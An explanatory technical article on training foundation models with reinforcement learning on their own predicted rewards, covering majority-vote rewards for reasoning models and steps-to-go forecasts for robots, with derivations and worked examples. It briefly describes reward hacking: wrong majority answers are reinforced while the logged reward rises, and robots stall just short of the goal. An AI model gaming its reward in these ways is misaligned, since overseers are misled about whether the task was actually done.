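# Self-improvement of pretrained foundation models by reinforcement learning on their own predicted rewards

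## What it means to learn from one's own predicted reward

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a number called the reward is assigned to the attempt, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the system, for example from a program that checks an answer against a key, a person who compares two replies, or a sensor that detects when a peg has gone into its hole. In a family of methods that has grown quickly since 2024, the model being trained supplies the reward. A robot controller predicts how many time steps remain until it finishes its task, and is rewarded when the prediction falls. A language model answers the same question dozens of times, and is rewarded for answers that match its most frequent one. "Self-improvement" here means that a model's weights change in response to scores produced by that model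 or a copy of it, not that AI systems do AI research.

Researchers train models on their own predicted rewards because outside scores are hard to obtain. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out that training on mathematics needs expert-written solutions, and training on code needs test suites and somewhere to run them. The problem is worse for robots. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) describe engineers training a policy, finding that the reward produced unintended behavior, revising the reward and starting again. Even a perfectly defined reward needs instruments to measure it in the physical world. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) look further ahead, to fields where models match or surpass human experts and nobody can reliably supply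 the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome of the task.

### From pretrained model to policy

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its prediction is compared with the token that actually follows. This first, long phase of training is called pretraining, and it produces a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights.

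A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat's policy starts random and improves by trial and error.

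A pretrained language model is already a policy, so reinforcement learning doesn't need to start from a random one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus every token so far, and the action as the next token. The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete, so researchers commonly treat the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A rollout is one complete attempt, whether a finished answer or a full robot episode.

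A reward is a score for what has happened, while a value function predicts the total reward that a given policy will collect from the present situation onward. The two are easy to confuse here because some robot methods compute the reward from changes in such a prediction.

In online training, the current policy generates the rollouts it trains on, so the data change as the policy changes. Imitation learning, the standard way to train robot foundation models when Ghasemipour and colleagues did their work, instead trains the policy to copy a fixed set of demonstrations.

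### How a score changes the weights

The simplest rule for turning scores into weight changes is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y)-b(x))\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points towards weights that make $y$ more probable. The factor in front of it sets the size and sign of the step, so answers that score above the baseline $b(x)$ become more probable and those below it become less probable. Lambert notes that a baseline that depends only on the situation, and not on the sampled action, reduces noise without changing the average direction. The formula is the same whatever produced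 $r$, so a model's own score can be used as $r$ without any other change.

The difference $r-b$ estimates the advantage of an answer. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, computes it with a learned value function, typically a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a group. The policy answers the same question $G$ times, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the others:

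$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The paper used 64 answers per question, while Zhao and colleagues used seven. Some variants, such as the one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), do not divide by the standard deviation. When a model scores its own answers and gives every answer in the group the same reward, all advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Scoring every answer too generously by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the group mean removes the excess, but ranking the answers wrongly does.

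Many recipes also charge the policy for drifting. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood at the start, and training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without achieving the intended task. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.005, and Lambert reports that many codebases for reasoning training now turn the penalty off. Turning it off is reasonable when an answer key supplies the reward, but it removes one of the few constraints on the policy when the model supplies its own.

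### The loop

Learning from a self-predicted reward runs through four steps.

1. The policy acts, producing several answers to each question in a batch, or a set of robot episodes.
2. The reward predictor, which is the model itself or a copy of it, scores each rollout without a reference answer or a task sensor.
3. The training algorithm turns the scores into advantages and updates the policy.
4. The cycle repeats with the changed policy.

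*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with a simple form of self-predicted reward. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters answers 16 questions 32 times each. The program finds the most frequent final answer to each question, gives reward 1 to the responses that match it and 0 to the rest, and then updates the model once. This takes no more compute than training with an answer key, because group-based algorithms already sample many answers per question.

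In Ghasemipour and colleagues' robot version, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model predicts throughout each episode how many steps remain. Changes in this prediction supply the reward, and a prediction close to zero counts as success and ends the episode, so a prediction error can distort both the reward and the decision to stop. A human operator can also end an episode that has gone wrong.

### Three sources of reward

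Pan and colleagues divide rewards for language models into rule-based, model-based and self-given. Leaving out the KL term, the corresponding objectives are

$$J_{\text{external}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

$$J_{\text{learned}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,]$$

$$J_{\text{self}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,\hat r_\psi(x,y)\,],\qquad \psi=\theta_0\ \text{or}\ \psi=\theta_k.$$

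In the external objective, $r$ is a fixed function, such as one that checks whether an answer matches a reference or whether a program passes its tests. It may contain mistakes, but it does not depend on $\theta$.

In the learned objective, $\phi$ denotes the weights of a separate reward model, which developers fit to human judgements and then hold fixed. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, by Lambert's account. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Pan and colleagues explain that it becomes less reliable as the policy changes and produces text further and further from the reward model's training data. It is also not fully independent of the policy. In Lambert's standard recipe, both start from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint. The reward model differs because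 it is then trained on human judgements, but the two may well share blind spots.

The self-predicted objective has no such layer between the policy and its score, unless someone has put human gradings into the model beforehand. Its predictor either stays frozen at the starting model's weights, $\theta_0$, or uses the current model's weights in round $k$, $\theta_k$. In the current-model case, $\theta$ determines both the distribution of answers and the reward. Differentiating both would give a gradient with two terms. One makes high-scoring answers more probable, and the other adjusts the weights so that the same answers score higher. The loop keeps only the first term and treats each round's scores as constants. Zhao and colleagues also tried optimising their confidence score directly as a loss function, and performance collapsed, while the policy-gradient version trained reliably. Even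 without the second term, updating the policy also changes how answers are scored, because the policy and predictor share weights.

When a model learns from its own predicted reward instead of an answer key, the largest change is that the reward goes wrong on the questions the model misunderstands. The misconception that produces a wrong answer also tends to raise that answer's score, and more samples do not help because they all come from the same model. Misprints in an answer key have no reason to fall on those questions in particular.

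Updating the predictor during training changes the reward that the policy learns from, which can help. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own majority votes and found that the votes became more accurate along with single answers, so later rounds had better labels. But an updated predictor can also drift away from the truth together with the policy. A frozen predictor does not change, but, like a separate reward model, it has to rate behaviour it was never trained on.

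Then there is the matter of where knowledge of correctness could come from at all. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a modest inequality for the majority vote. If $Y$ is a sampled answer, $R(Y)$ its true reward and $R_{\mathrm{MV}}$ the reward that the vote assigns, then

$$I(R(Y);R_{\mathrm{MV}})\le I(R(Y);Y),$$

where $I$ measures shared information. The vote cannot carry more information about the truth than the sampled answer does. A perfect answer key would reach that ceiling, and the vote usually stays below it. The broader point needs no theorem. A self-predicted reward for a written answer is a function of the weights, the prompt and the randomness of sampling, and repeating the loop adds no fourth ingredient. He and colleagues accordingly call such rewards "limited by what the model already knows".

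Information about correctness must therefore come from pretraining, from demonstrations or other human examples, or from the environment. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how much pretraining contributes by replacing the pretrained reward predictor with one that had the same architecture but random initial weights. After fine-tuning on the smaller sets of demonstrations, that predictor gave hardly any useful improvement.

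Robots have an advantage over language models because their environment can correct them. When a gripper drops a peg, the next camera image shows the peg falling, and the model's forecast of remaining steps rises. The model still does the scoring, but the image it scores records a real physical event. A language model that scores its answers to an algebra problem by voting among them gets no such correction.

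A model trained on its own predicted rewards can still exceed its starting accuracy. It can already have the ability to find an answer that it usually misses in a single attempt, and voting or longer reasoning can bring that answer out. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models exceeded the accuracy of the starting model's own majority vote, which the researchers had expected to be the upper limit.

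### One question, answered wrongly 60% of the time

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 36. The model outputs 42 in 60% of its rollouts, 36 in 30%, and various other numbers in the remaining 10%. A typical sample of ten rollouts contains six 42s, three 36s and one other number.

With an answer key, the three rollouts that correctly answer 36 get a reward of 1, and the group mean is 0.3. Without dividing by the standard deviation, each 36 has an advantage of +0.7 and every other rollout has −0.3. With a majority-vote reward, the six rollouts that wrongly answer 42 get the 1 instead, and the mean is 0.6. Each 42 then has an advantage of +0.4 and each 36 has −0.6, so the update pushes each correct rollout down harder than it pushes each 42 up.

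He and colleagues work out where this leads under a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales everything to sum to one, so that a majority share $p$ becomes

$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

For $\beta=1$, the share of 42 rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of 36 falls from 30% to 15%. Rewarding agreement with the answer key would instead have raised 36 from 30% to 54%. At the much smaller values of $\beta$ used in practice, the optimum puts practically all the probability on 42. One gradient step moves the model only part of the way there, but the next vote starts from a larger wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle with a popular wrong answer whose vote share grows each round.

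The training log would show the reward rising throughout. The average reward equals the share of rollouts in the majority, so at $\beta=1$ it rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while accuracy halves. Freezing the predictor would not correct the answer to this question, because the starting model's majority answer is also 42. A reward model trained on human judgements might correct it, if those judgements covered the mistake.

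Now suppose the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The correct answer wins the vote, and by the same formula its share rises from 40% to 64%. The logged reward rises in this case too.

### How the idea developed

Robotics research used this idea first, measuring progress in time. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained one network to predict how many steps the current policy takes from one state to another, used the negative of that distance as the policy's reward, and relearned the distance as the policy changed. In eight hours, a robot hand learned from camera images to turn a valve by 180 degrees. The only human input was a person choosing, ten times, the end state closest to the goal. The method used no foundation model. It learned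 distances only from pairs of states within the same episode, so it left out attempts that never reached the goal and made a risky short route look better than a safe longer one. Adding up the distances along the whole path countered this.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model grade its own replies out of five. They then trained it on pairs of its highest- and lowest-graded replies using direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a REINFORCE-style update. They started with 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 sample gradings that agreed with human rankings. Instruction following improved from round to round, but mathematics and logical reasoning did not.

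Researchers applied label-free reinforcement learning to those subjects in 2025. In April, Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without the answers, and raised its score on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. In May, Shafayat and colleagues applied the vote to larger training sets, and Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the model's confidence in its own text. Most of these experiments use open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their numbers may not hold for much larger models.

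Ghasemipour and colleagues finished their robot work at Google DeepMind in April 2024, a year before the papers on label-free reasoning, but did not publish it until September 2025. They built the time-step forecasts of Hartikainen and colleagues into a pretrained vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and had real robots practise with the resulting model. One task was to push a banana around a table, although the demonstrations included no bananas.

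Theory has developed more slowly. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described when label-free training works as an unsettled question. A month later, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that the field lacked a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

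## How a forecast of the time remaining becomes a reward

If a robot forecasts that a task will take 20 more steps, and after a movement forecasts 12, the movement brought the end of the task 8 steps closer. Ghasemipour and colleagues built their whole reward from such subtractions. Before the robots practised, the model learned from demonstrations both to act and to forecast.

### Learning to act and to forecast from the same recordings

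Each training example contains an observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took, and a goal $g$ that the same demonstration reached at a later time $t'$. The model learns from two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_t\mid o_t,g)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{steps-to-go}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(t'-t\mid o_t,g)\big].$$

The imitation loss falls as the model gives more probability to the demonstrator's action, and the steps-to-go loss falls as it gives more probability to the number of steps that really remained. Nobody has to label that number, because it follows from the recording's time stamps. The demonstrations don't have to be efficient, as long as they reach their goals.

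One network learns to output both actions and forecasts, and the text of its prompt determines which. A forecast is a single token. For LanguageTable, a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 100 steps into 50 bins with one token each. For Aloha, a robot with two arms, they used one token for every number up to 300. The model therefore gives a probability to each possible duration, and the shape of that distribution is informative. In one Aloha rollout, the gripper let go of a peg too early. Nearly all the probability had been on a quick finish, and one frame later it had spread over several peaks, from a fast recovery to a slow one. In another, a socket began to slip, and the distribution widened immediately even though the slip was barely visible in one of the four cameras and not visible in the others.

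The reward uses only the average of this distribution, the expected steps-to-go:

$$d(o,g)=\sum_k k\;p(\text{steps-to-go}=k\mid o,g).$$

An average can be misleading when the distribution has two peaks. If finishing in 5 steps and finishing in 45 are equally likely, the forecast is 25 steps, even though finishing in 25 may be very unlikely. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the average because it is simple and linked to value functions. They left it to later work to explore versions that give more weight to bad outcomes.

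### From forecast to weight update

The reward for an action is the drop in the forecast:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g).$$

It is positive when the task has come closer to completion and negative when the robot has lost ground.

The success detector ends an episode as soon as $d(o,g)\le s$, where $s$ is a very small number of steps. Without this rule, much of the collected data would show a robot sitting idle after finishing the task. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the threshold reliable even with few demonstrations, and much more reliable than training the model to classify images as success or failure. They give no figures for the comparison and don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no label only separates the end of an episode from everything before it, while steps-to-go gives each frame its own target, so the model also learns how a scene looks 10 steps or 3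 steps before the end.

The detector depends on what the cameras show. In a simulated Aloha task, the robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end. The researchers added a small bonus for meeting the true success condition, so the reward in that task was partly external.

Once an episode is over, the program computes the rewards from the frozen predictor's forecasts and adds them up from each step $t$ to the last step $T$:

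$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{\,T-t}\,r_T.$$

This sum is the return, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Ghasemipour and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value, and one fifty steps later for about 0.5%. Discounting also favors faster routes to the goal. With $\gamma=1$, the rewards would add up to the first forecast minus the last one, so a slow route would score the same as a fast one.

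The policy then trains on the REINFORCE loss $-c\,R_t\log p(a_t\mid o_t,g)$. The constant $c$ is 0.05, chosen roughly to keep the weight $c\,R_t$ between about −1 and 1. Each round collects enough data for 16 updates on batches of 64 examples, and the program discards any leftover data before the next round.

### A dropped object, worked through

Suppose a robot picks up an object, drops it, picks it up again and carries it almost to its destination, where the success detector ends the episode. The forecasts are 20, 12, 25, 10 and 2.

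| Action | Forecast before | Forecast after | Reward | Return ($\gamma=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the object up | 20 | 12 | 8 | 14.28 |
| Drops it | 12 | 25 | −13 | 6.98 |
| Picks it up again | 25 | 10 | 15 | 22.2 |
| Carries it to the goal | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The returns are easiest to compute from the bottom. The last action has a return of 8, the one before it has 15 + 0.9 × 8 = 22.2, and the drop has −13 + 0.9 × 22.2 = 6.98. The drop has by far the lowest reward in the episode, but its return is still positive because a good recovery came right after it.

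REINFORCE weights each action by the return, not by the reward. The drop therefore gets a weight of 0.05 × 6.98, or about +0.35, and the update makes the robot more likely to repeat the mistake in the same position. Picking the object up again gets a weight of 1.11, about three times as much.

The number is positive because the robot went from a forecast of 12 to a forecast of 2 in three steps. At the demonstrators' pace, with the forecast falling by one per step, that would have taken ten steps and returned about 6.5. Even with the drop, the robot was faster than the demonstrations, and the return spreads the credit for the good result over every action that came before it.

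Other rollouts have to correct the mistake. If the robot keeps hold of the object and the forecast goes from 12 to 4 to 2, the return is 9.8. Training now pushes up the probability of both actions, but probabilities must add up to one, so on average the action with the larger return becomes more likely and the other less likely. In a small batch, chance can reverse this. Subtracting the average of the two returns, 8.39, as group-based methods do with their baselines, would give the drop a negative weight immediately.

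A slower recovery would also make the return of the drop negative. If the robot had hesitated for five steps before picking the object up again, the return would have been −1.2. A discount factor $\gamma$ below about 0.64 would make it negative even with the fast recovery. But a small $\gamma$ makes the update depend on one or two forecasts and gives little credit to an awkward move that makes a later success possible.

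Dropping an object can sometimes help the robot finish a task. In one Aloha rollout, the policy had picked up the peg at an angle that made insertion impossible, and the forecast of the time remaining stayed high. When the policy dropped the peg again, the forecast fell because the robot could now grasp it properly. A hand-written penalty for every drop would have discouraged this correction.

### Why the forecast is a value function

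Consider a simple reward of −1 for every step on which the goal is not yet reached and 0 once it is. If $\mu$ is the demonstrator's policy, which may be a person or another program, the total reward that $\mu$ expects to collect from here on is minus the number of steps it still needs:

$$V^{\mu}(o_t,g)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[-\sum_{i=t}^{T}\mathbb{1}[\,o_i\text{ does not satisfy }g\,]\Big]=-d(o_t,g).$$

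The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The paper and project page by Ghasemipour and colleagues both omit the "not" from the formula, so the printed version would penalize the robot only when it is at the goal. The paper's verbal description is correct, and the rest of its derivation follows it.

Replacing $d$ with $-V^\mu$ in the reward, then adding and subtracting $\gamma V^\mu(o_{t+1})$, splits the reward into two parts (leaving out $g$ for brevity):

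$$r_t=V^\mu(o_{t+1})-V^\mu(o_t)=\underbrace{(1-\gamma)V^\mu(o_{t+1})}_{\text{core reward}}+\underbrace{\gamma V^\mu(o_{t+1})-V^\mu(o_t)}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

Shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, can teach unintended behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

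Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the form of shaping that avoids such problems. One can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ without changing which policies are optimal. Over a whole path the additions cancel, except for a starting value that the policy cannot influence and a term at the end. Any other form of added reward can change the best policy unless one knows more about the task. In one of their examples, a grid where each step gives a reward of $-1$, the potential was minus the estimated number of steps to go. They estimated that number from the distance to the goal, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues learn the estimate from demonstrations.

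Ng and his co-authors added their shaping to a task reward, but the steps-to-go method has no task reward. Once the shaping cancels, the core reward alone determines which policy is best. At $\gamma=0.9$, the core reward is −2.5 for a step that ends 25 steps from the goal and −0.2 for a step that ends 2 steps away. The policy with the highest total reward is therefore one that soon reaches states from which the demonstrators finished quickly.

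### When time runs out

Adding up the split rewards gives the return

$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}V^\mu(o_{i+1})+\gamma^{\,T-t+1}V^\mu(o_{T+1})-V^\mu(o_t).$$

The last term, $V^\mu(o_t)$, is a baseline that reduces noise. Ghasemipour and colleagues leave out the middle term in their simplified version. This does little harm after a success, because the final forecast is close to zero. In the worked example, leaving out the term changes the first return from 14.28 to 15.59.

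When an episode times out, the simplified formula can give a result far from the actual return. If a robot is stuck and the forecast stays at 60 until the episode reaches its maximum length, every reward is zero and so is every return, but the formula gives 54 for the last action. This doesn't affect the training program, which adds up the rewards directly.

The missing term equals the core reward the robot would collect if it stayed in its final state forever, so a stuck robot is still penalized when a time limit or an operator ends the episode.

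*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that in ordinary shaping, the end term can change the optimal policy when training cuts episodes short. The standard fix, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates, is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. *Event2Reward* (2026) does this for a learned progress signal, which it adds to a reward from the environment. The same fix would harm Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, because setting the final forecast to zero after a time-out would give the stuck robot a reward of 60 for failing.

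### The temptation to stop just short

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, object to using the plain difference in progress as a reward. Their derivation matches the one above, with progress measured from 0 to 1. They conclude that this reward favours reaching an almost finished state and staying there, which they call a "semantic trap". They assume that the episode never ends, so the end term vanishes. If completing the task ends the episode, the end term remains, and finishing still scores higher than stalling.

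The margin is small, though, and the risk of failure on the last step can outweigh it. Suppose the robot holds a peg just above its hole, with a forecast of 2. Waiting earns a reward of 0 and finishing earns 2. If a failed attempt raises the forecast to 25 and the robot never recovers, the reward is −23. Trying is then better than waiting only if the chance of success is above 92%, while a robot whose only goal was to finish the task should try at any odds. If the robot can usually recover from a failed attempt, the required chance is lower.

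Tan and colleagues saw stalling on real robots. When they removed the policy-invariant shaping from their system, average success on three tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots settled in states that were good enough. Their full method uses the discounted form of Ng and co-authors, plus a bonus of 1 when predicted progress reaches 0.95. This bonus also comes from the reward predictor, so it encourages the robots to finish but doesn't confirm that they have. Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots improved with the plain difference, so the risk of stalling depends on the task.

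### How the policy can beat its demonstrations

The core reward favours states that the demonstrators handled well, but it doesn't require the policy to copy their actions. A KL penalty would discourage new actions even where they are better. With the steps-to-go reward, a robot can move in ways that no demonstrator did without losing reward, provided that it reaches states from which the demonstrators would have finished soon.

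Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves across a plane to a random target. They made the demonstrations bad on purpose with a controller that visits five waypoints before it heads for the target. A policy trained to imitate them makes the same detours. After practicing on its own predicted reward, without any true reward, the policy moves almost directly to the target.

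For example, suppose the forecast is 100 at the start, because the demonstrations still have the whole tour left, and 10 near the target, where most of them are almost finished. The controller lowers the forecast by about one per step. A policy that goes straight to the target in 15 steps lowers it by six per step, and its return is several times higher. The demonstrations never included the direct route, but they did show that positions near the target are close to the end.

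This is an easy test. The networks are small and not pretrained, and there is nothing to drop or break. The test shows that the method can remove wasted time from demonstrations that all succeed.

### Failures that the demonstrations leave out

The quality of the forecast depends on the range of situations in the recordings. For the Aloha task, the researchers collected 800 human demonstrations in simulation, trained a small policy on them, and used that policy to generate up to 15,000 episodes. The resulting datasets contain only successful episodes, but the time limit was long enough to allow recovery from mistakes. The model could therefore learn how long it takes to recover from a dropped peg, but it had no examples in which the peg was never recovered.

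Because the dataset contains only successful attempts, risky states look better than they are. If the demonstrator recovers from a state in 20 steps half of the time and never recovers otherwise, the model still learns to forecast 20. So $-d$ is the demonstrator's value function among successful attempts, and it matches $V^\mu$ only if every attempt succeeds. Hartikainen and colleagues' learned distances had the same weakness. The choice of tokens also limits the forecast to at most 100 steps on LanguageTable and 300 on Aloha, with no token for "never".

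The pull towards familiar states does not protect the robot here either. It works if the predictor gives unfamiliar states a long forecast, and nothing in the training ensures that. A policy that practises by trial and error will reach states that no demonstrator visited, where the predictor must extrapolate. Ghasemipour and colleagues call this a key challenge and suggest using broader data or labelled rollouts from robot policies.

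Later systems train on failures directly. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) also predicts the steps remaining until success, but it includes failed episodes and ends each one with a large penalty. A state that often leads to failure then gets a low value even if the successful attempts from it were quick. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) likewise combines a penalty of one per step with a penalty for failure. Both methods need a success or failure label for every episode, so they bring back some of the external reward that steps-to-go was meant to replace.

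## What robots gained from practising on their own predicted progress

Ghasemipour and colleagues gave their real robots no success or failure labels during practice. After about 20 hours, the robot arms pushed one block to another in 87–88% of attempts, up from 62–63%. Training on four times as many demonstrations had brought no improvement.

### How a practice session ran

The policy and the frozen predictor both start from PaLI, the 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, after its training on demonstrations. They don't always start from the same point in that training, because the model may predict best at one point and act best at another. The difference was large for Aloha, the two-armed robot. The model's errors on recordings held back from training were lowest after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, but the policy performed poorly at that point. After 100,000 to 300,000 steps, the policy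 succeeded far more often, even though it predicted the held-back actions less accurately.

Each episode starts with an instruction such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The policy acts until the success detector detects success, time runs out or the operator stops the episode. The detector runs in the background and checks the latest camera image each time it finishes the previous one, so it may skip some.

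Each round of updates uses 1,024 actions. If an episode takes 50 steps, that is about 20 episodes, or seven for each robot in a group of three. Using each attempt only once requires more robot time. The researchers accepted this because REINFORCE avoids training on an older policy's data and training a value function on its own estimates, both of which can make reinforcement learning unstable. They also kept the image-processing part of the policy fixed, hoping to make training more stable, but didn't test whether this helped.

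Besides the robots, practice used 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips (or 64 older ones) for the policy and eight more for the reward predictor and success detector.

### Practice compared with more demonstrations

The table gives success rates from four experiments. Percentages in the practice column are shares of the full demonstration set for the same kind of task.

| Experiment | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice | Imitation alone |
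|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated LanguageTable | 45% | 75% | about 1% | 60% with 8 times the demonstrations |
| Real LanguageTable | 62–63% | 87–88% | about 3%, in 20 hours | 62% with 4 times the demonstrations |
| Trained on real robots, practised in simulation | 22% | 59% | about 3% | about the same with 80% of the simulated demonstrations |
| Pushing a banana | 63% | 85% | 8 hours on two robots | no comparison |

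The simulated LanguageTable dataset contains 181,020 recordings that people made, with 78,623 different instructions. The researchers trained starting policies on 10%, 20% and 80% of it. Each policy then practised pushing one block to another, the kind of task in about 47% of the instructions. The 45% success rate in the table is for the policy trained on 10% of the data. After practice that added 10% to its robot time, it succeeded 75% of the time. For block-to-block tasks, it used about 8,500 demonstrations and 850 practice episodes, and it did better than a policy trained on 68,000 demonstrations alone. All the policies reached at least 1.5 times their starting success rate with less than 2% extra episodes, and the results hardly differed across three random seeds.

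The researchers ran the experiment on real robots three times. One run started from 80% of the demonstrations and used three robots. The other two started from 20%, the first with three robots and the second with four. Each run took four hours a day for five days. The added practice equalled 3% of the full dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues' project page gives it as 15%, which is the same amount measured against the 20% subset.

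More demonstrations of the same kind made no difference on the real robots, so a shortage of demonstrations can't have held the policies back. Amin and colleagues point to compounding errors, a known weakness of imitation learning. A small slip takes the robot to a position the demonstrators seldom got into, where the policy has little to copy and is likely to slip again. When the robot practises, the policy learns from the positions its own mistakes lead to.

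The comparison somewhat favours practice, because every practice update trains the policy on the block-to-block task that the researchers tested, while about half of the demonstrations teach something else. The researchers make the amounts of data comparable by counting only block-to-block episodes for both practice and demonstrations. But they don't report results for a policy that finished its training on block-to-block demonstrations alone, which might have narrowed the gap.

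The researchers noticed that real robots practising one task also got better at other LanguageTable instructions, though they give no figures. They also had the robots practise all the instructions, and success rates rose, but they left those results out of the paper because some operators had set up the robots wrongly.

Practice also saves more human work than you would estimate from the episode counts. Demonstrating by remote control takes one person per robot, whereas a single operator looked after all the practising robots. A 20-hour run on four robots therefore yields 80 robot-hours of practice for 20 hours of one person's time.

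The simulated two-armed task, in which Aloha inserts a peg into a socket, was harder. The policy has to output 70 numbers at a time (five successive positions for each of 14 joints) from four camera views of only about 100 by 100 pixels each. With 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes, it outperformed a policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations and came close to one trained on 15,000. This saved simulated episodes rather than human work, because a small policy had generated all the demonstrations.

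### What pretraining contributed

A higher success rate doesn't prove that the forecasts were accurate. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, points out that a robot's gains reflect the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together. Ghasemipour and colleagues isolated the reward's effect in simulated LanguageTable by starting every policy from PaLI and changing only the reward predictor.

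The predictor with random initial weights hardly helped after the smaller sets of demonstrations, and its results varied erratically between runs. The Uni-PaLI predictor started from an image model and a language model that had been trained separately, so it began without training in connecting images with text. It did better than random weights but clearly worse than PaLI at every dataset size. Practice with the PaLI predictor produced better policies from 20% of the demonstrations than practice with Uni-PaLI did from 80%.

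Joint pretraining on pictures and text therefore improved the predictor more than quadrupling the number of demonstrations did. A likely reason is that the predictor has to find the blue moon and the red pentagon in the image before it can forecast how long it will take to bring them together. PaLI can already connect such words with shapes and needs the demonstrations mainly to learn the timing, whereas Uni-PaLI has to learn both from the demonstrations.

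The policy had the same pretraining as the PaLI predictor, but it was far less successful when trained by imitation alone. Recognising that a block is getting closer to its target is easier than finding the push that moves it there, and practice uses predictions of progress to train the policy to find better pushes.

The experiment doesn't show that the reward has to come from the policy's own model. Both alternatives had less pretraining than PaLI, and the experiment didn't include an unrelated model with equally good pretraining. The frozen predictor and the policy are separate networks from the first update onwards, so a predictor from another source might work just as well.

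### New surroundings and a new object

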